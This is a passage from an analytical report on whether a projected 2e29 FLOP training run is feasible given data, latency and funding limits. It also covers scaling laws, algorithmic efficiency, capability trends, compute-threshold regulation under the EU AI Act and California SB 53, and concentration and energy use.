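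Developers can train on the same text several times. Nesov cites research in which up to about five passes were nearly as good as new data, and up to 15 were still somewhat useful. Five passes over the indexed web would come close to 2,800 trillion tokens, but only if developers used all of it, including the large part they now discard as low quality. If Nesov's ratio is right, ordinary text won't be enough, and the projection depends on video or synthetic data.

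### Latency

The most distant limit is that some training steps have to happen in order. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. Extra chips let a developer process larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra examples hardly improve the update. Then the only way to use more data is to run more batches, which takes more time.

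For a large cluster, Epoch AI estimated a minimum delay of about 400 microseconds per layer and batch, mostly because chips have to wait for each other's results. It assumed a batch size of 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4. A 2e29 FLOP run with 820 trillion tokens would have about 14 million batches. If the run takes nine months, each batch can take 1.7 seconds, enough for more than 4,000 layers, which is far more than current models have. A two-month run would leave time for only about 950, so short runs would bring this limit closer as well.

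Moving data between chips causes problems sooner. With technology like the H100, it starts to lower utilisation in runs above 1e28 FLOP, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), which puts the absolute limit at about 1e31 FLOP. The projected run lies between the two, so it would be possible, but each chip might do less useful work than the calculations above assume. Faster connections or larger groups of closely linked chips would help, and developers have several years to build them.

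### Money

Epoch AI left investment decisions out of its 2024 study. It estimated that the cluster for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and said only that such spending was plausible. According to the January 2025 report, it was unclear whether the returns would justify the expense.

Epoch AI was more confident in its report *AI in 2030*, which forecast that training compute would keep growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year and reach about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, half the level in the projection. The hardware would cost around $200 billion. AI companies' revenue had been roughly tripling each year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. Spending plans already supported the compute trend until 2028. Epoch AI still called investment a key uncertainty, because investors could lose interest if capabilities stalled.

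Nesov thinks funding will limit the growth of training compute. He estimates that the cost of the largest training systems has been growing by a factor of 2.35 a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55.

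On Nesov's figures, the 2028 system could train a model with 5e28 FLOP. If training compute then grew 1.4 times a year, it would reach 2e29 about four years later, in 2032. Nesov assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and switching to 8-bit would roughly double the compute and bring the date forward to about 2030. So the projection could still hold despite a sharp slowdown in 2028, as long as growth until then was as fast as Nesov expected. Growth has been slower so far. He calculated that OpenAI's Texas site would have enough chips in 2026 to train a 4e27 FLOP model, but Astra used only about a quarter of that compute.

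A commenter argued that compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year after the slowdown, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to accept lower profits. Nesov replied that lower profits would give only a one-off gain in compute. With the commenter's growth rate, the 16-bit date would move only from 2032 to 2031.

The commercial evidence since then is against an early slowdown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI as a whole probably passed that mark, since its annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year after GPT-5's release.

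You and Bye are unsure whether this will last. Coding agents caused much of the recent jump, and growth could slow once most potential customers have them, or continue for longer if better models keep opening up new kinds of work. Nesov doubted reasoning training because he saw no public evidence in 2025 that it generalised far beyond competition mathematics and coding, but coding alone has turned out to be worth a great deal.

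The companies are spending the money on compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that its spending is growing 4 times a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and technology companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Some of this goes to leases and maintenance, and even record spending isn't enough to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

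These companies can't keep paying for such growth out of their current income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their investment was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes an argument similar to Nesov's. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years, and they may run into competitors who want the same chips before then. From then on, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion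 in 2027, that means over $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

A single training run could keep growing for longer than a company's total compute, because it starts as a small share of that total. If yearly additions of computing capacity grow only 1.5-fold from now on, a 2e29 FLOP run at the end of 2029 would need about 11% of the world's AI chips for roughly five months. That is near the bottom of the range Epoch AI assumed in 2024, but about ten times Astra's share. The developer would have to take most of those chips from experiments and paying customers, when demand for AI has already pushed up GPU rental prices by about 30% in 2026.

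## What the projection implies for capabilities and policy

Developers pay for larger training runs because past increases in compute made models better in a predictable way. The main evidence is a set of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments. They relate the resources used in training to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. In simplified form:

loss = floor + constant / compute^exponent

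The floor is the loss that remains however large the training run is, since no model can predict text perfectly. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same modest share of the remaining loss above the floor.

According to Bengio, scaling laws have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute. The projected 10,000-fold increase is small by comparison, but it would take developers to scales that nobody has tried, where the pattern might not continue.

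Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, a developer wouldn't know what the model can do. For example, the ability to add large numbers when told to work step by step appeared suddenly once language models passed a certain size. Researchers call such abilities emergent and disagree about how predictable they are. So in January 2025, someone could have estimated the loss of a 2e27 FLOP model without knowing whether it could do a week of programming.

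### Would scaling be enough?

The experts who worked on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report disagreed about what further scaling could achieve, and Bengio set out both positions. Some researchers thought that more scaling, combined with refinements to existing methods, could produce AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. They pointed out that scale had already overcome many limits. GPT-1 could rarely write a coherent paragraph, and the best score on MATH, a test of mathematical word problems, rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024.

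Others thought that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had limits that scale would not remove. They thought models relied at least partly on memorised patterns and lacked common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. In one experiment, adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary school maths problems cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5%. Another model had learned that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany, but couldn't reliably say who the ninth chancellor was. These critics thought further progress might need conceptual breakthroughs.

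Memorisation can't fully explain the models' results, since they had also reached medal level on new problems from the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science. Bengio didn't take a side, but suggested that reasoning models might be another way to make progress if larger training runs brought diminishing returns.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. Bengio estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, efficiency grows roughly 3 times a year, or 27 times over the three years to the end of 2026.

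Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute and its algorithms are 27 times as efficient, effective compute rises 2,700-fold.

The 27 is much less certain than the 100. Bengio attached a warning about uncertainty to the efficiency rate, and newer estimates vary widely:

- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 2.1 times a year.
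- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, or 9 for frontier models, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 that includes post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the figure in its title for how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

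The table shows how much this matters. The last column uses GPT-6 Astra's 45-fold increase in compute over GPT-4 instead of the projected 100-fold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Effective compute at 100 times GPT-4 | Effective compute at 45 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 800 | 360 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 45,000 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 12.5 million | 5.6 million |

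Whether the compute projection was right makes a difference of about two. The efficiency rate makes a difference of thousands.

The estimates are so uncertain because researchers need to know each model's training compute, capabilities and release date, and all three are known for few models. Models also soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, which makes it difficult to compare them over long periods. Many estimates assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI says that correcting this assumption could lower one of its own estimates by a factor of up to nine.

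Multiplying the two gains may also be wrong because it assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. By the paper's estimate, changes that help more at larger scales account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured logarithmically. If so, much of the apparent improvement in algorithms results from more compute, and slower growth in compute would slow efficiency gains too.

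That result relies on experiments below 1e18 FLOP, which the paper extrapolates to 1e23. It also leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks could explain much of the progress. For example, a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early model made this way, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Better data would also help explain why models improved so much in 2025 while training compute hardly grew.

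### How much compute explains

The January 2025 report listed three things that most experts agreed AI couldn't do: useful robotic tasks such as housework, consistently avoiding false statements, and long independent projects such as several days of programming. All three were still on the list in February 2026. At that time, the best systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and the length of task they could handle was doubling every seven months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that by 2030 AI systems would complete tasks lasting several days with an 80% success rate.

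Models overcame the limit on programming sooner. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. There are signs of this at OpenAI, where contributors to Codex, the company's coding agent, added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

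Training compute can't explain all of this progress. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, in a year when the known record for training compute didn't rise. Since the first reasoning models came out that September, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models without reasoning.

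The scores of individual models also don't rise in proportion to compute. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, a rise of 24 points with only about 2.4 times the compute. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 139. Astra then reached 166, 16 points above GPT-5, with around 20 times GPT-5's compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a way to divide up the credit. It models capability, on its own scale, as:

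capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + software quality

Software quality, meaning everything that gets more capability from the same compute, rises by about 0.297 a year. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the 45-fold increase in compute would add 0.64 to capability, and three and a half years of software improvement would add about 1.03, so compute would account for 38% of the progress. Compute's share would be about half if efficiency improved 3-fold a year and about a third if it improved 10-fold. The full 100-fold increase in compute would have added only another 0.13, about as much as five months of software progress.

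This rough calculation leaves out the compute used for experiments and for letting models reason at length, and it undercounts training compute if efficiency depends on scale. But it suggests that training compute, the subject of the projection, is one important cause of progress among several.

Neither side of the scaling debate was entirely right. Developers quickly overcame a limit that sceptics had stressed, and they did so without abandoning deep learning. But they needed reinforcement learning, better data and more computation at inference as well as larger pre-training runs. Whether reasoning models count as a refinement of existing methods or as the kind of breakthrough the critics had in mind is partly a matter of definition.

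Using AI has also become cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

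That figure tracks the cheapest model that can reach each score, so it reflects what a buyer would pay by always switching to the best deal. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed posted prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Algorithmic efficiency, cheaper hardware and competition all lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove the effects of hardware and competition, and attributes a fall to about a third of the previous year's price to more efficient algorithms.

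### Regulation by compute threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

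In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit checks, until December 2027 or later (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

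The projected level for 2026, 2.1e27 FLOP, is 210 times the EU's threshold and 21 times California's. If the largest runs grow that much, many smaller ones will cross the thresholds as well. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 1e25 FLOP. In May of that year, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 1e26, based on trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released:

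| Scenario | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 |
| Median | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 |

The median projection was that 10 models would be above California's threshold at the start of 2026. It assumes that the compute of the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, which is faster than the recent rate, so the median figures may be too high. But even in the conservative scenario, 61 models are above the threshold by 2030.

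The best argument for thresholds is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so a regulator can prepare in advance, while nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Thresholds also spare most small companies and universities, since a 1e26 FLOP run cost roughly $100 million in 2025, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP and another 22 that might have exceeded that amount. A regulator therefore needs developers to disclose their compute figures voluntarily, or it needs the power to require them.

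A more serious problem is that compute is an unreliable guide to capability. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Grok 3 was above California's threshold and the more capable GPT-5 was below it. Models can also be improved after pre-training with little additional compute. In the review that Bengio cites, techniques for doing this typically improved a model as much as five times more pre-training compute would have. Counting all post-training compute, as California does, therefore hardly helps.

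Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed threshold over time. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a 1e25 FLOP model from the end of 2023 with only about 4e23 FLOP at the end of 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. The paper concludes that monitoring has to cover more computing capacity over time, or cover a lot from the start.

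Regulators have reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. A lower threshold would catch efficient models with dangerous abilities, but it would also cover many others. In May 2025 there were at least 324 models above 1e23 FLOP. A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the number manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a rising threshold could exempt models that are still dangerous, such as one that can help someone build a weapon.

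Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute only has to identify which developers to examine first, and that model tests can then determine what happens next. The EU's system partly works this way, since the Commission can add or remove models. Lawmakers can also revise the thresholds, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. A threshold seems worth having if it's used this way, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

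### Concentration, inequality and energy

If progress depends on very large training runs, few companies can take part. Bengio warned in January 2025 that a state-of-the-art model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a handful of companies would probably make most of the important decisions about AI. A flaw in one widely used model could also cause failures in banking, healthcare and other sectors at once. The cost of competing has risen steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and more than 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

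Most low- and middle-income countries also have far less computing capacity than rich ones, which Bengio considers a major reason why AI research is concentrated in a few Western countries and China. Of the 33 very large models (those trained with more than 1e25 FLOP) that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025, American companies developed 26 and Chinese companies four, while the other three came from France and Saudi Arabia. Efficiency gains help poorer countries use and adapt existing models, but they also help the leading companies, which can apply the same methods with far more compute.

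Data centres are also using more electricity. They used 240 to 340 terawatt-hours in 2022, excluding cryptocurrency mining, and the International Energy Agency puts the figure for 2025 at about 485. AI accounts for only part of this, and training for only part of AI's share. Google and Meta reported in 2022 that running finished models took 60 to 70% of the energy they used for AI. A forecast of training compute is therefore not enough to predict how much electricity AI will need.
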